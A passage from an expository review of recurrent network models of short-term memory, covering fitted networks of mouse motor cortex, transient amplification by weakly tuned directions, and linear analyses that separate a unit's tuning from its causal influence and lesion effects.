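One of their other tasks tested memory for a sample as well as a rule. The network received two streams of stimuli. Sometimes nothing indicated which stream mattered until after the second stimulus, so the network had to remember the first stimulus in both streams. Halving the connections between inhibitory units greatly reduced the information about the first stimulus. Weakening the other classes of connections had much less effect.

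However, inhibitory units in the 2021 networks mostly inhibited units with the opposite preference, whereas those in Aquino and colleagues' networks more strongly inhibited units with the same preference. These findings don't contradict each other, because the preferences were for samples in one case and rules in the other, and the tasks and types of unit also differed. But we can't assume that the mutual-inhibition circuit carries over from one set of networks to the other, even though the same class of connection was critical in both.

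Aquino and colleagues found that recordings from mice gave some support to their account of how context affects perception. When other researchers silenced a type of inhibitory neuron that mainly inhibits other inhibitory neurons, activity in the visual cortex carried less information about whether a pattern belonged to a figure or to its background. The mice had nothing to remember, so this result provides little evidence about memory.

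Lesioning connections doesn't replace labelling units by their activity. Both research groups needed activity labels to find out which inhibitory units were connected to which, and to change the inhibition between some groups of units but not others. They then tested the circuits they had found. Osako and colleagues identified their memory cluster from its activity, but nobody has yet shown which connections within it, or between it and the other units, keep the tone in memory. In a fitted network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, researchers could weaken each class of connection in the memory cluster during the delay while leaving all of its units active.

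## Weakly selective neurons that control a remembered choice

Strong tuning can be a poor guide to which neurons control a memory, although the neurons in Osako and colleagues' memory cluster were clearly tuned to the tone or the planned response. In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to another part of the mouse brain and disturbed their activity during the delay. Disturbing the units that best distinguished left from right had little lasting effect, while disturbing a few dozen barely tuned units could reverse the choice.

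### Ten dimensions for thousands of neurons

The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds for a "go" cue, and then licked left or right. As in other delayed-response tasks, the memory could be of the planned lick. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues pooled recordings of 7,884 neurons from many sessions with 28 mice. The neurons were in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which mice need to sustain choice-related activity. The researchers fitted separate networks to the 3,640 neurons from the left hemisphere and the 4,244 from the right. Each unit had to reproduce one neuron's average activity on correct left trials and on correct right trials.

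The units follow the rule

τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + φ_i(Σ_j J_ij r_j + I_i)

Here r_i is the firing rate of unit i, I_i is its external input, τ is 40 milliseconds, and φ_i is an S-shaped function with a separate maximum for each unit. In an ordinary network of 4,244 units, training could set each of the 18 million connections J_ij independently. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues instead built all of the connections from a small number P of activity patterns, or dimensions:

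J_ij = Σ_l Σ_l′ A_ll′ u_il u_jl′

Here u_il is the weight of unit i in dimension l, and both sums run from 1 to P. A signal from unit j reaches unit i in three steps. Unit j adds to the activity along dimension l′ in proportion to u_jl′, dimension l′ drives dimension l with strength A_ll′, and dimension l changes unit i in proportion to u_il. With ten dimensions, this low-rank network uses 42,440 weights and 100 interaction strengths in place of the 18 million connections.

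Three of the dimensions are coding dimensions. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found them in the recordings as the weighted combinations of neurons that best separated left from right trials during the tones (the sample dimension), in the last 600 milliseconds of the delay (the choice dimension), and just after the go cue (the response dimension). Training pulled the network's first three dimensions toward these. The remaining, residual dimensions have to be orthogonal to the coding dimensions and to one another, but training gave them no other role.

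A network with three dimensions explained nearly 90% of the variance in the average activity, but its dimensions were about 80 degrees away from the coding dimensions in the data. A network with 12 dimensions explained 97% of the variance and also matched the coding dimensions. Networks with 10 to 12 dimensions predicted held-out trials best, and most of the analysis uses ten, seven of which are residual.

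### Pushing the network off course

To test a dimension, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues added input along it for 100 milliseconds of the delay. They withheld the go cue and ran the network for 0.9 seconds past the cue's usual time so that its state could settle. Left and right trials normally end at two different points on the choice dimension. A left trial counted as a flip if it ended within a quarter of the distance between these points from the usual right endpoint. Because the network does not lick, they used the choice dimension as a proxy for the lick, which it predicts well in mice.

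Early in the delay, a push along the choice dimension moved the activity, which then drifted back to its normal path. Similar pushes along a few residual dimensions sent the network to the opposite endpoint. Each of these dimensions accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variance. Some resembled known signals, such as a ramp or the average activity of all the neurons, while others had no obvious relation to the task. The pattern was the same in both hemispheres and in networks with 9 to 13 dimensions.

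Pushes in random directions outside the ten dimensions had no effect. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues take this as evidence that the ten dimensions are the causal ones, but the connectivity formula nearly guarantees this result. The units influence one another only through those ten dimensions, so activity outside them can barely spread. The comparison that matters is between the choice dimension and the residual dimensions.

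Training determines the residual dimensions as a group, but not the exact direction of each one. If we rotated the seven among themselves and adjusted A to match, every connection in the network would stay the same. We can therefore safely conclude only that the group contains directions that strongly influence the choice.

Experimenters can stimulate or silence chosen neurons in a mouse's brain, but they can't push its activity along a chosen dimension. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues therefore ranked the units by their weight in the choice dimension or in an influential residual dimension, and disturbed up to 30 of the top units in each ranking for the first 100 milliseconds of the delay.

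| | Choice-selective units | Residual-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing in the delay | 14 spikes per second | 4 spikes per second |
| Difference between right and left trials | 15 spikes per second | 0.3 spikes per second |
| Effect of disturbing the group | Separation of left and right shrinks, then recovers | Separation of left and right disappears |

If the averages weight left and right trials equally, the discrimination index is about 0.54 for the first group and 0.04 for the second. A search for sample-selective or choice-selective units in the delay would pick out the first group and probably discard the second. Yet disturbing 20 to 30 units of the second group, less than 1% of the network, made the network end in the same place on left and right trials, so one kind of trial had flipped and the other had not.

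Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues chose these units for their weights in a dimension they already knew to be influential. Weak tuning did not make the units influential, and thirty weakly tuned units chosen at random might have no effect.

The size of the pushes is another concern. Activity varies little along a residual dimension, so a push that is ordinary for the choice dimension might move activity along the residual dimension far outside its normal range.

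An analysis of the animals' mistakes partly answers this. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted a network to single trials from one session, with 102 neurons recorded at the same time. They gave each trial its own small constant input, which might represent a slow change in the mouse's alertness or thirst. A decoder could distinguish correct from incorrect trials with more than 90% accuracy using these inputs alone. Adding input in the direction that separated the two kinds of trial turned correct trials into errors. With the total size of the added input held fixed, input only along the coding dimensions did not reliably produce errors, but input with a larger residual share did.

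These inputs are closer to the fluctuations in a real mouse. However, they were fitted to activity from the whole trial, including the lick, so the input on an error trial may partly reflect the error instead of causing it.

### How a small push grows

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues explain this by transient amplification, in which a small disturbance grows for a while before fading. It requires one-sided influence between patterns of activity. Suppose pattern 1 drives pattern 2, which drives pattern 3, and at each step a pattern passes three times its activity to the next and keeps none. A push of 0.1 to pattern 1 becomes 0.3 in pattern 2, then 0.9 in pattern 3, and then disappears. The same push to pattern 3 disappears after one step without growing, because pattern 3 drives nothing.

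Something like this happens early in the delay in the fitted networks. The tone leaves a small difference between left and right trials in activity patterns that lie partly along the residual dimensions. These patterns drive others more strongly than the others drive them back, so the difference grows as it moves from pattern to pattern and ends up mostly along the choice dimension. A push to an early pattern grows in the same way, but a push along the choice dimension does not, and activity still arriving from the other dimensions returns the network to its original path.

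Mathematicians call these one-sided interactions "non-normal". Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues measured them with the Henrici index, which is 0 if the interactions between dimensions are symmetric and 1 if they run entirely in one direction, as in the three-pattern example. The average across 40 networks was 0.78, but a ten-by-ten matrix of random numbers typically scores about 0.7, so the index alone is weak evidence that training produced a special structure.

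The timing of the flips is better evidence. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues rearranged the interactions into an ordered list of patterns, in which each pattern drives only those on one side of it. Patterns that tended to grow were active mainly early in the delay, and pushing them then often flipped the choice. Patterns that tended to fade were active mainly around the lick, and pushing them had an effect mostly near the go cue. The most strongly amplified directions lay mostly in the residual group, but so would most random directions, because seven of the ten dimensions are residual.

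### Two endpoints

Amplification can't continue forever, because every unit has a maximum firing rate. When Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues withheld the go cue, their networks settled into one of two stable states, one for each choice. Small disturbances to these states died away, so the states are discrete attractors.

Choice-selective neurons are good markers of the remembered choice because every trial is near one of two states by the end of the delay. The choice dimension separates these states almost by definition, since Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues computed it from activity at the end of the delay. A neuron with a large weight in that dimension will therefore differ strongly between left and right trials, whatever pushed the network toward either state.

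A boundary separates two attractors, and the network settles into the one on its side. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (2026), which also fits networks to recordings from mice choosing between left and right, describes a saddle point on this boundary. A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts the network's state from some directions and repels it in others. Early in the delay, a small push can grow and carry the network across the boundary.

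Pushes along the choice dimension were harmless at first, but they flipped the choice more and more often as the delay went on. This is probably because the early patterns have died down by then and no longer correct a push, and because the choice dimension is the most direct route from one attractor to the other. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues write that choice-selective neurons reflect the decision but do not control it, which fits the first part of the delay much better than the last.

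### Stimulating chosen neurons in mice

In work published in 2021, Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann had already used light to activate groups of eight neurons in a circuit of about 100,000 in living mice and watched how the rest responded. According to Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists identify brain circuit motifs that support short-term memory* (2021), activating a memory neuron tended to increase activity in nearby memory neurons, as expected if they excite one another. The researchers concluded that the circuit contains many small clusters that can each hold a memory.

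Activating even these tiny groups changed the animals' behaviour, but neurons that seemed to belong to one memory sometimes drove the opposite action. Daie and colleagues could predict when this would happen from changes in the wider network, but not from the tuning of the activated neurons.

Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023), in *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, offered an explanation based on recordings in ALM. They estimated how much a unit of activity in each direction would influence the choice. The difference between left and right grew as it passed through a sequence of directions. The early directions carried little selectivity but had a large predicted influence, and the late directions had the reverse. A neuron's tuning was therefore only weakly related to its predicted influence, and many neurons that preferred one choice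 were predicted to promote the other.

Those predictions came from correlations, so the stimulation experiments were an important check. Stimulation that produced activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones and biased the animals' choices as predicted. This is the best evidence that amplification happens in the mouse and not only in fitted networks. But the light excites whole neurons, and each neuron contributes to both early and late directions, so nobody has produced activity along one direction alone in a mouse's cortex.

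Other experiments have also found influential neurons with weak tuning. One group used light to map influences among more than 20 million pairs of excitatory neurons in mouse motor cortex. The neurons with the strongest effects on their neighbours were only weakly tuned to the target of the movement and the reward. In the cortical area that receives signals from the whiskers, activating neurons that had not responded during the task biased which side a mouse reported. This task had no memory component, so the result supports the general point that weakly tuned neurons can be influential, but not the account of the delay.

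### When most of the circuit is missing

A close fit to the recordings doesn't guarantee that a network, including those of Osako and colleagues, works as the brain does. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* by recording from artificial networks whose mechanism they knew. Both of their main examples had to add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one pattern to the next and has no self-sustaining pattern.

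Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a five-dimensional model to each recording. Both models fitted well and were line attractors. One common score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of a model's longest time constant to its second longest, and researchers treat anything above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, but for the chain this result was entirely an artefact.

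The mistake arises because a model with five dimensions is too small to contain a long chain of units. A chain of 1,000 units can hold a signal for roughly 1,000 times as long as one unit can, but the model can match such slow activity only with a pattern that sustains itself. Qian and colleagues found the same bias in nonlinear networks, where the fitted models could contain stable fixed points and repeating loops that the original networks lacked. But when the original network was a line attractor, the fit recovered it correctly.

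This is a serious problem for the ALM networks. If the circuit has about 100,000 neurons, the 4,244 neurons from the right hemisphere are about 4% of it. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues reply that the bias turns one-sided interactions into attractors, but their fits remained strongly one-sided. They conclude that their model has about the right number of dimensions.

The reply works for the amplification, because missing neurons would tend to hide it, but not for the two attractors, because missing neurons can create that kind of structure. The attractors need other evidence. On a few trials, the experimenters delayed the go cue from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. The recorded activity had levelled off along the choice dimension by 1.2 seconds, as the network predicted, although a slow drift could look much the same over 0.6 seconds. Stronger support comes from the earlier experiments in which activity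 in mouse premotor cortex returned to one of two endpoints after a flash of light.

As another check, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) trained networks only on the task, without fitting them to recordings, so every unit was visible and partial recording could not distort the result. Residual directions with little variance but a large influence on the choice appeared as training put more pressure on the networks to keep their activity low. The networks also needed noise during training to keep their choice activity stable when the go cue came late. Networks trained with both noise and moderate pressure toward low activity reproduced the time course of choice activity in ALM and the influence of the residual directions. Networks can therefore learn this mechanism from the task, which makes it more plausible that the cortex uses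 it.

A good fit doesn't show how many dimensions the cortex uses. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats ALM activity in a similar task, with a 2-second delay, as approximately two-dimensional, and its model also predicts which way the mice lick. In the recordings that Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues used, five dimensions captured more than 95% of the variance in average activity, so a model can leave out the influential residual directions and lose very little accuracy.

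Missing brain regions are as much of a problem as missing neurons. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (2023) reports that briefly disturbing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, early in the delay caused a lasting bias in ALM's choice activity. A model of ALM alone can represent any such influence only through connections within ALM. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues extended their model to include 1,932 neurons in the motor thalamus, which exchanges signals with ALM, but not the superior colliculus. In that model too, pushes along some of the thalamus's residual dimensions disrupted the cortical choice, while pushes along its choice dimension had little effect.

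Information about wiring may help more than additional recordings. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), models had to reproduce activity from a simulated zebrafish brain with known connections. One simulated population depended on input from another, but an unconstrained model replaced much of this input with false feedback inside the receiving population. When a model was given the connections between the two populations, but not their strengths, it recovered the right pattern of strengths. The ALM networks have no comparable constraint, and a single unit can excite some units while inhibiting others.

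### Forming a memory and holding it

Controlling which memory forms is different from holding the memory afterward. Similarly, moving a railway switch before a train arrives changes which track the train takes, but the switch doesn't keep the train on that track once it has passed.

The early pushes measured control over which memory forms, because they came while the difference between left and right was still growing, and the outcome was the state in which the network eventually settled. After a flip, the network held the wrong choice as firmly as it would have held the right one. The disturbance of 20 to 30 units also measured control over which memory forms, since it ended 1.1 seconds before the go cue. It shows that those units can determine the choice, but not that they store it.

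Recordings from the prefrontal cortex also suggest two stages. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (2023) compares the recorded activity with the directions that a network would amplify most and the directions in which activity would persist longest. Activity left the amplifying directions quickly and moved into the persistent ones slowly, later in the delay. Early in the delay, the two sets of directions together captured less than half of the variance, so much of the activity must have been in some intermediate stage. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) likewise note that neither attractors nor feedforward sequences alone can explain such changing activity.

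The late pushes are closer to a test of memory holding, because the network was by then near one of its attractors and pushes along the choice dimension could dislodge it. Osako and colleagues' memory cluster was also necessary late in the delay, so the two studies disagree less than their results for strongly tuned neurons suggest. But pushing a network out of a stable state doesn't identify the connections that made the state stable.

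To find those connections, an experimenter could wait until the fitted network had settled and then set the interactions from the residual dimensions to the choice dimension to zero. If the activity for left and right choices stayed apart, the choice dimension could sustain the memory by itself once it had formed. If the activity converged, the residual dimensions would help store the memory as well as control it.

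## A linear network in which tuning and causal influence can be calculated

The fitted networks of motor cortex have thousands of units, so it is hard to see why their most selective units had so little influence on the choice. In a small linear network, we can calculate a unit's tuning and influence exactly. William Qian and Cengiz Pehlevan analyse such a network in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026). They ask which memory mechanism is best when a network has to keep its weights small, its activity low or its output free of noise.

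### The stimulus-recall model

The network receives a number, waits, and has to give the number back:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t)

y(t) = cᵀx(t)

The vector x lists the activities of the N units. The term −x makes an isolated unit's activity decay with a time constant of 1, and all times below are in multiples of that constant. W contains the connection strengths between units. The input u(t) is a very brief pulse of size z at time 0, and b lists how strongly the pulse drives each unit (in the first section, b stood for constant offsets). The output y is the sum of the activities weighted by the readout weights in c. The network has no S-shaped function, so activities can take any value.

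The output has to equal z at time τ, the end of the delay, and can do anything at other times. The pulse sets the state to bz. Running the network for a time t then multiplies the state by the matrix exp((W − I)t), the many-unit version of ordinary exponential decay, where I is the identity matrix. The network therefore solves the task if

cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

Countless choices of W, b and c satisfy this condition. Qian and Pehlevan look for those that minimise an activity penalty plus λ times a weight penalty. The activity penalty is the sum of the units' squared activities over all time after a pulse of typical size. The weight penalty is the sum of the squared entries of W and b. A large λ therefore favours small weights, and a small λ favours low activity. They also fix the length of c at 1, because otherwise a network could have arbitrarily low activity and a large c that scaled it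 back up at the readout.

### Small weights favour one persistent mode

If only the weights matter, the best connections are

W = αccᵀ

The matrix ccᵀ picks out the activity along the direction c and feeds it back along c. Activity in that direction decays at a rate of 1 − α, while activity in every perpendicular direction decays at the normal rate of 1. The pulse has to make up for the decay, so b points along c and has a length of exp((1 − α)τ). The weight cost is then

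α² + exp(2(1 − α)τ)

For a delay of 10, this is 8.2 at α = 0.9, 2.2 at α = 0.99 and 2 at α = 1. An α slightly above 1 would reduce this further, but activity would then grow forever, so the best stable network has α as close to 1 as possible. Qian and Pehlevan prove that no other stable W does better at delays longer than 1.

With α = 1, this is the line attractor from the first section. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) proposed that a brainstem circuit stores eye position along such a line, and that learning has to tune the circuit's feedback precisely.

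Ordinary training produces nearly the same network. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent (repeatedly changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error) lines up W, b and c along a single direction. For delays longer than 2, α ends up above 1 unless the modeller caps it there. With a delay of 10, the formula for the end of training gives an α of about 1.15, so the signal starts small and grows. Training can therefore produce a single mode that stays active through the delay even though the task doesn't require a steady output.

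### Low activity favours a chain

The persistent mode uses a lot of activity. At α = 1, its activity never fades, even after the network has answered. A lower α lets it fade but requires a larger pulse. The activity penalty is lowest at α = 1 − 1/(2τ), where it is 2.72τ, or 27 for a delay of 10.

A network can do much better by staying nearly silent until just before the readout, but its size limits how well this works. For a given W, consider the largest squared output the network can produce at time t per unit of activity cost, and let s(t) be the sum of this quantity over N perpendicular readout directions. Qian and Pehlevan show that s(t) never increases and that the area under its curve is N, so τ × s(τ) is at most N. The squared output per unit of activity cost for a single readout can't exceed s(τ), so an output of 1 at time τ has an activity cost of at least τ/N.

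A chain comes close to this limit. If x_i is the activity along direction i, the chain follows

dx_i/dt = −a x_i + k x_(i+1)

Each direction decays at rate a and drives the one numbered just below it with strength k. The readout depends only on direction 1. If k is larger than a, the signal can grow as it travels along the chain. If a = N/τ, k is very large and the input is spread along the chain in the best proportions, the activity cost approaches πτ/N. For N = 100 directions and a delay of τ = 10, that is 0.31, compared with 27 for the persistent mode.

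The directions need not be single units. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) had shown that a chain of network states can hold a memory and that a network full of recurrent connections can contain such a chain.

Long chains need strong connections, so the weight cost limits their length. For a chain of m directions, the total cost is roughly τ/m + λm³/τ², apart from constant factors. The best length is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so doubling the length requires λ to be 16 times smaller. These exponents depend on assuming a chain, which isn't the only good solution. Qian and Pehlevan also construct a network from oscillations of different frequencies that line up at the readout time, with an activity cost of about 2.3τ/N. Both solutions amplify the signal and spread it over many directions.

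When they optimised networks of 30 or 50 units numerically, low values of λ produced chains with some feedback. As λ fell, the connections used steadily more directions, but the activity stayed within a few dimensions because the amplified activity near the readout was much larger than the rest. Recording only the activity would therefore have missed most of the mechanism.

Random connections do poorly on both measures. If σ is the strength of the connections, where 0 means no connections and 1 is the edge of instability, both measures grow at least as fast as exp(2(1 − σ)τ). At σ = 0.5 and τ = 10, this factor is about 22,000. The signal fades so much during the delay that the pulse must be very large for the remaining signal to be readable.

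### Influence and variance

To measure a direction's influence, nudge the state at time t by a small amount ε along that direction and divide the change in the output at time τ by ε. For a direction v of length 1, the result is

influence = vᵀ q(τ − t), where q(s) = exp((W − I)ᵀ s) c

To find the influence of a single unit, let v be 1 for that unit and 0 for the others.

In the persistent mode with α = 1, all the activity lies along c. A nudge along c has an influence of 1 at any moment of the delay, and a nudge in any perpendicular direction has none.

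In a chain, the two separate. Take three directions with a = 0.3, k = 3 and τ = 10, and let the pulse enter only at direction 3. An entry of 0.045 is enough to give an output of 1. Halfway through the delay, the network looks like this:

| Direction | Activity | Share of variance | Influence | Activity × influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (entry) | 0.010 | 0.008% | 25.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.7% | 3.35 | 0.50 |
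| 1 (readout) | 1.12 | 98.2% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A nudge to direction 3 is amplified in two later steps, while a nudge to direction 1 can only decay. Direction 1 therefore has the least influence, even though activity along it differs most between stimuli. Direction 3 has over a hundred times as much influence, but any analysis that ranked directions by variance would discard it.

The last column adds up to 1, as it does at every moment of the delay in any linear network that solves the task. This is because each direction's activity times its influence is the amount it will contribute to the final output, and these contributions must add up to the whole output. A network with very low activity must therefore have at least one direction with very high influence.

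"Causal importance" can mean how much a direction contributes to the normal answer or how much disturbing that direction would change the answer. Influence measures the second. The last column shows that directions 1 and 3 contribute equally to the normal answer, although their influence differs greatly. A direction can be very sensitive to disturbance while carrying only a modest part of the signal. Similarly, pushes along residual dimensions flipped the choice in the motor-cortex networks, but this does not show how much of the signal those dimensions normally carry.

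### The conflict with noise

Noise in the units acts as a stream of random nudges, and influence determines how much of each one reaches the output. If independent noise of strength σ (no longer the connection strength) enters every unit throughout the delay, the variance of the output is

σ² ∫ ‖q(s)‖² ds, from s = 0 to τ

The three-direction chain has an activity cost of 12.6, less than half that of the best persistent mode. But its output has a standard deviation of 67σ, compared with 2.5σ for the persistent mode.

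Some conflict is unavoidable. Let E_x be the activity cost and E_q the integral of ‖q(s)‖² over all time. Because the contributions always add up to 1,

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

The three-direction chain is far above this limit, so it is especially inefficient. When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty γE_q and let the weight penalty shrink toward zero, the optimised networks came close to the limit. Their total activity stayed nearly constant throughout the delay at about γ^(1/4), or 0.32 for γ = 0.01, whereas without the γE_q penalty it had almost vanished. A network that has to resist noise therefore needs some activity during the delay, even when it is also optimised to limit activity.

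Small weights, low activity and resistance to noise conflict much less in feedforward linear networks, because they favour similar solutions. A recurrent network applies the same connections repeatedly, so the amplification that keeps activity low also acts on noise that enters during the computation.

Qian and Pehlevan's result is compatible with an older one that seems to point the other way. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) studied how well noisy linear networks remember past inputs. As *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) explains, their measure of total memory can grow in proportion to N in a chain, but is only 1 in a network whose units each hold their own value. Ganguli and colleagues compared the signal with the noise, and a chain with the right input amplifies both, whereas Qian and Pehlevan fix the size of the output and measure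 the noise in absolute terms. Ganguli and colleagues also found that if units saturate, memory can grow no faster than the square root of N, so chains benefit much less from extra units.

### From the linear model to motor cortex

Qian and Pehlevan found the same trade-off in networks of 80 tanh units that had to remember +1 or −1. With a large λ, the networks stored the two values at separate stable fixed points. Below a critical λ, these fixed points disappeared, and the activity followed a path that peaked only when the output was due. The networks with the lowest activity were again the most sensitive to noise.

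Their model of motor cortex has 128 units with positive firing rates. The training used one summary of the recordings, the average activity along the choice dimension on left and on right trials, and did not fit individual neurons. The output had to follow these curves until just after the go cue, and the rest of the response served as a test. Networks pushed strongly to keep activity low failed the test because their output died away too soon, while the output of networks pushed strongly to keep weights small did not die away at all. Networks with an intermediate setting did best.

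As described earlier, pressure to save activity also made residual directions more influential. A brain might therefore control a choice through weakly tuned directions because doing so saves activity. This explanation is plausible, but the best balance between the penalties on firing and connections came from comparing networks with the recordings, not from measuring the resources a mouse uses for them. Qian and Pehlevan also note that neurons may be under pressure to stay near a baseline level of activity instead of a low one.

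### The same memory in different units

We have so far calculated tuning and causal influence for directions, but the labels apply to individual units. We use the persistent mode with α = 1 and b = c, and set z to 1 for sample A and 0.5 for sample B. We consider two choices of c in a network of three units.

If c = (1, 0, 0), the only connection is from unit 1 to itself, with strength 1. After sample A, unit 1 stays at 1 for the whole delay and the other two units stay at zero. A researcher would label unit 1 delay-active and sample-selective, and could correctly call it the memory unit.

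If c = (1, 1, 1)/√3, all nine connections, including those from units to themselves, have a strength of 1/3. After sample A, each unit stays at 0.577. The readout gives each unit a weight of 0.577, so the output is 3 × 0.577² = 1, as before. All three units are now delay-active and sample-selective, and each has a discrimination index of 0.33, the same as unit 1 in the first network.

The second network is a rotation of the first. If Q is a rotation matrix, replacing W with QWQᵀ, b with Qb and c with Qc leaves the output unchanged at every moment. Both costs also stay the same because rotation preserves lengths, and noise of equal strength in every unit has the same effect in both networks. Nothing in the task favours one network over the other, so the number of memory units depends entirely on the choice of axes.

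Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, report a broader separation between internal activity and function in two-layer linear networks. These networks can compute the same function with different internal activity, or different functions with similar activity. They found that activity and function can vary independently much less in networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights.

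Rotating a chain can be even more misleading. Suppose a unit combines the three directions of the earlier chain equally. Halfway through the delay, its activity is 0.74, with 88% coming from direction 1, and its influence is 16.6, with 88% coming from direction 3. The unit looks both strongly tuned and important, so lesioning it would seem to confirm that strong tuning identifies influential units, even though the two properties come mostly from opposite ends of the chain.

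### Hiding a unit and lesioning it

In the network with three equal units, if we hide one unit from the readout, the other two keep their normal activity and the output falls to 2/3. The drop of 1/3 is a fair measure of the hidden unit's share of the stored value.

A lesion does more damage. With one unit at zero from the start of the delay, each remaining unit receives feedback from two units instead of three. The feedback strength falls from 1 to 2/3, so the activity decays at a rate of 1/3. The output is

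(2/3) exp(−τ/3)

For τ = 10, this is about 0.02. The factor 2/3 comes from losing the unit's own share, and the exponential comes from losing the support it gave to the others. Someone who saw only the lesion result might conclude that the unit held 98% of the memory, and would conclude the same about each of the other two.

A timed lesion can separate the two effects. If we briefly set the unit to zero and then let it recover, the network settles at 2/3 of its original value. If the lesion lasts for a time d, the network keeps a fraction (2/3) exp(−d/3), regardless of when in the delay the lesion occurs. Extrapolating the loss to a lesion of zero length gives the unit's share of the stored value, and the additional loss from longer lesions measures how much the unit helps maintain the rest.

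With N equal units, removing a fraction p of them leaves 1 − p of the output if we hide them from the readout, and (1 − p) exp(−pτ) if we lesion them for the whole delay. For 128 units and a delay of 10, the results are:

| Units removed | Output after hiding them | Output after lesioning them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

Lin and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their reinforcement-learning agents, which tolerated the loss of many more units at the readout than in the network itself. No unit in the linear example is special, so this kind of gap can arise without a specialised group of units.

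Losing a single unit can have too little effect on accuracy to notice. Suppose the stimuli are +1 and −1, the network answers with the sign of its output, and the output has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Lesioning one unit out of 128 lowers accuracy from 99.96% to 99.9%, which no ordinary experiment would detect. Lesioning ten lowers it to 92%, and lesioning thirty lowers it to 60%.

Even the larger losses are easy to repair. After a lesion of one unit in 128, strengthening the remaining connections by a factor of 128/127 stops the decay, because it restores the total feedback to 1. Much of the damage therefore comes from shifting the total feedback away from 1, not from losing information that only the missing unit held.

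### What changes in nonlinear networks

A function such as tanh acts on each unit separately, so rotating a network that includes one changes what it computes. If we apply tanh to the activities before the readout, the first three-unit network outputs tanh(1) = 0.76 and the second outputs √3 × tanh(0.577) = 0.90. The different ways of dividing the work among units are therefore no longer all equivalent under rotation.

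Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity makes single units special. He trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using activation functions that acted along tilted axes instead of along single units. After training, the activity clustered around the tilted axes, not the single units. This suggests that single units are special in ordinary networks only because the nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

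How much this helps with labelling units depends on their activation function. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained RNNs on 15 tasks, many with a memory period. In networks whose activities could only be positive, groups of units specialised in particular computations, such as remembering a direction. Lesioning one group mainly harmed the tasks that used its computation. Tanh networks had similar specialised patterns, but these did not correspond to individual units.

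This is partly because two computations interfere least when their activity patterns are perpendicular. Patterns that use the same units can be perpendicular if activities can be negative, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) show. When no activity is negative, however, two patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, which favors separate groups of units. A penalty on activity favors them further. Clustering units by their activity is therefore more likely to find real divisions in the networks of Osako and colleagues, whose units had positive activities, than in an LSTM.

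Task difficulty also matters. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a result for feedforward networks whose activities match, up to a linear transformation, both before and after a nonlinear layer. If the task requires at least m of the layer's d units to be nonlinear, then at least a fraction m/d of the units must each have a single counterpart in the other network. A linear network can solve stimulus recall, so m is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any such counterparts. If a task needed ten nonlinear units in a layer of 128, the guarantee would cover only 8% of the layer. The theorem doesn't cover recurrent networks, but it is consistent with Moody and colleagues' finding that single units had clearer roles in small networks than in large ones.

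Lesions still remove support as well as storage in a nonlinear network, but stable fixed points can limit the damage. Suppose 128 tanh units share the feedback of the one-unit memory with w = 2 from the first section, so each connection has strength 2/128. Lesioning 30 units reduces the feedback to 1.53, which is still enough for two stable states. The output falls to 0.70 of its normal value and stays there however long the delay lasts, compared with 0.07 in the linear network at τ = 10. Once the lesion includes half of the units, the feedback is too weak to hold either state and the memory fades. Single units are even harder to detect in this network because the others compensate for most of the loss.

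The formula for influence also carries over, except that each unit's influence now depends on the path the network is following, because a unit close to its maximum activity barely responds to a nudge. A researcher can still calculate the influence of every unit at every moment by running the equations backward from the output along that path. Qian and Pehlevan did this for their tanh networks and found that total influence was again roughly inversely related to activity. The calculation holds only for small nudges, so it cannot predict what happens when a large push or a lesion carries the network across the boundary between two attractors.

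## Memory units in LSTM language models and Mamba

Rotating the linear network could spread one memory unit's function over many units without changing the output. Gated networks allow less of this, because each unit has its own store and a gate that acts only on that store. A researcher can therefore use a unit's gate to calculate how long the unit keeps its content, instead of guessing from its activity.

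### Reading retention from a gate

An LSTM unit updates its store, the cell state c, like this:

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

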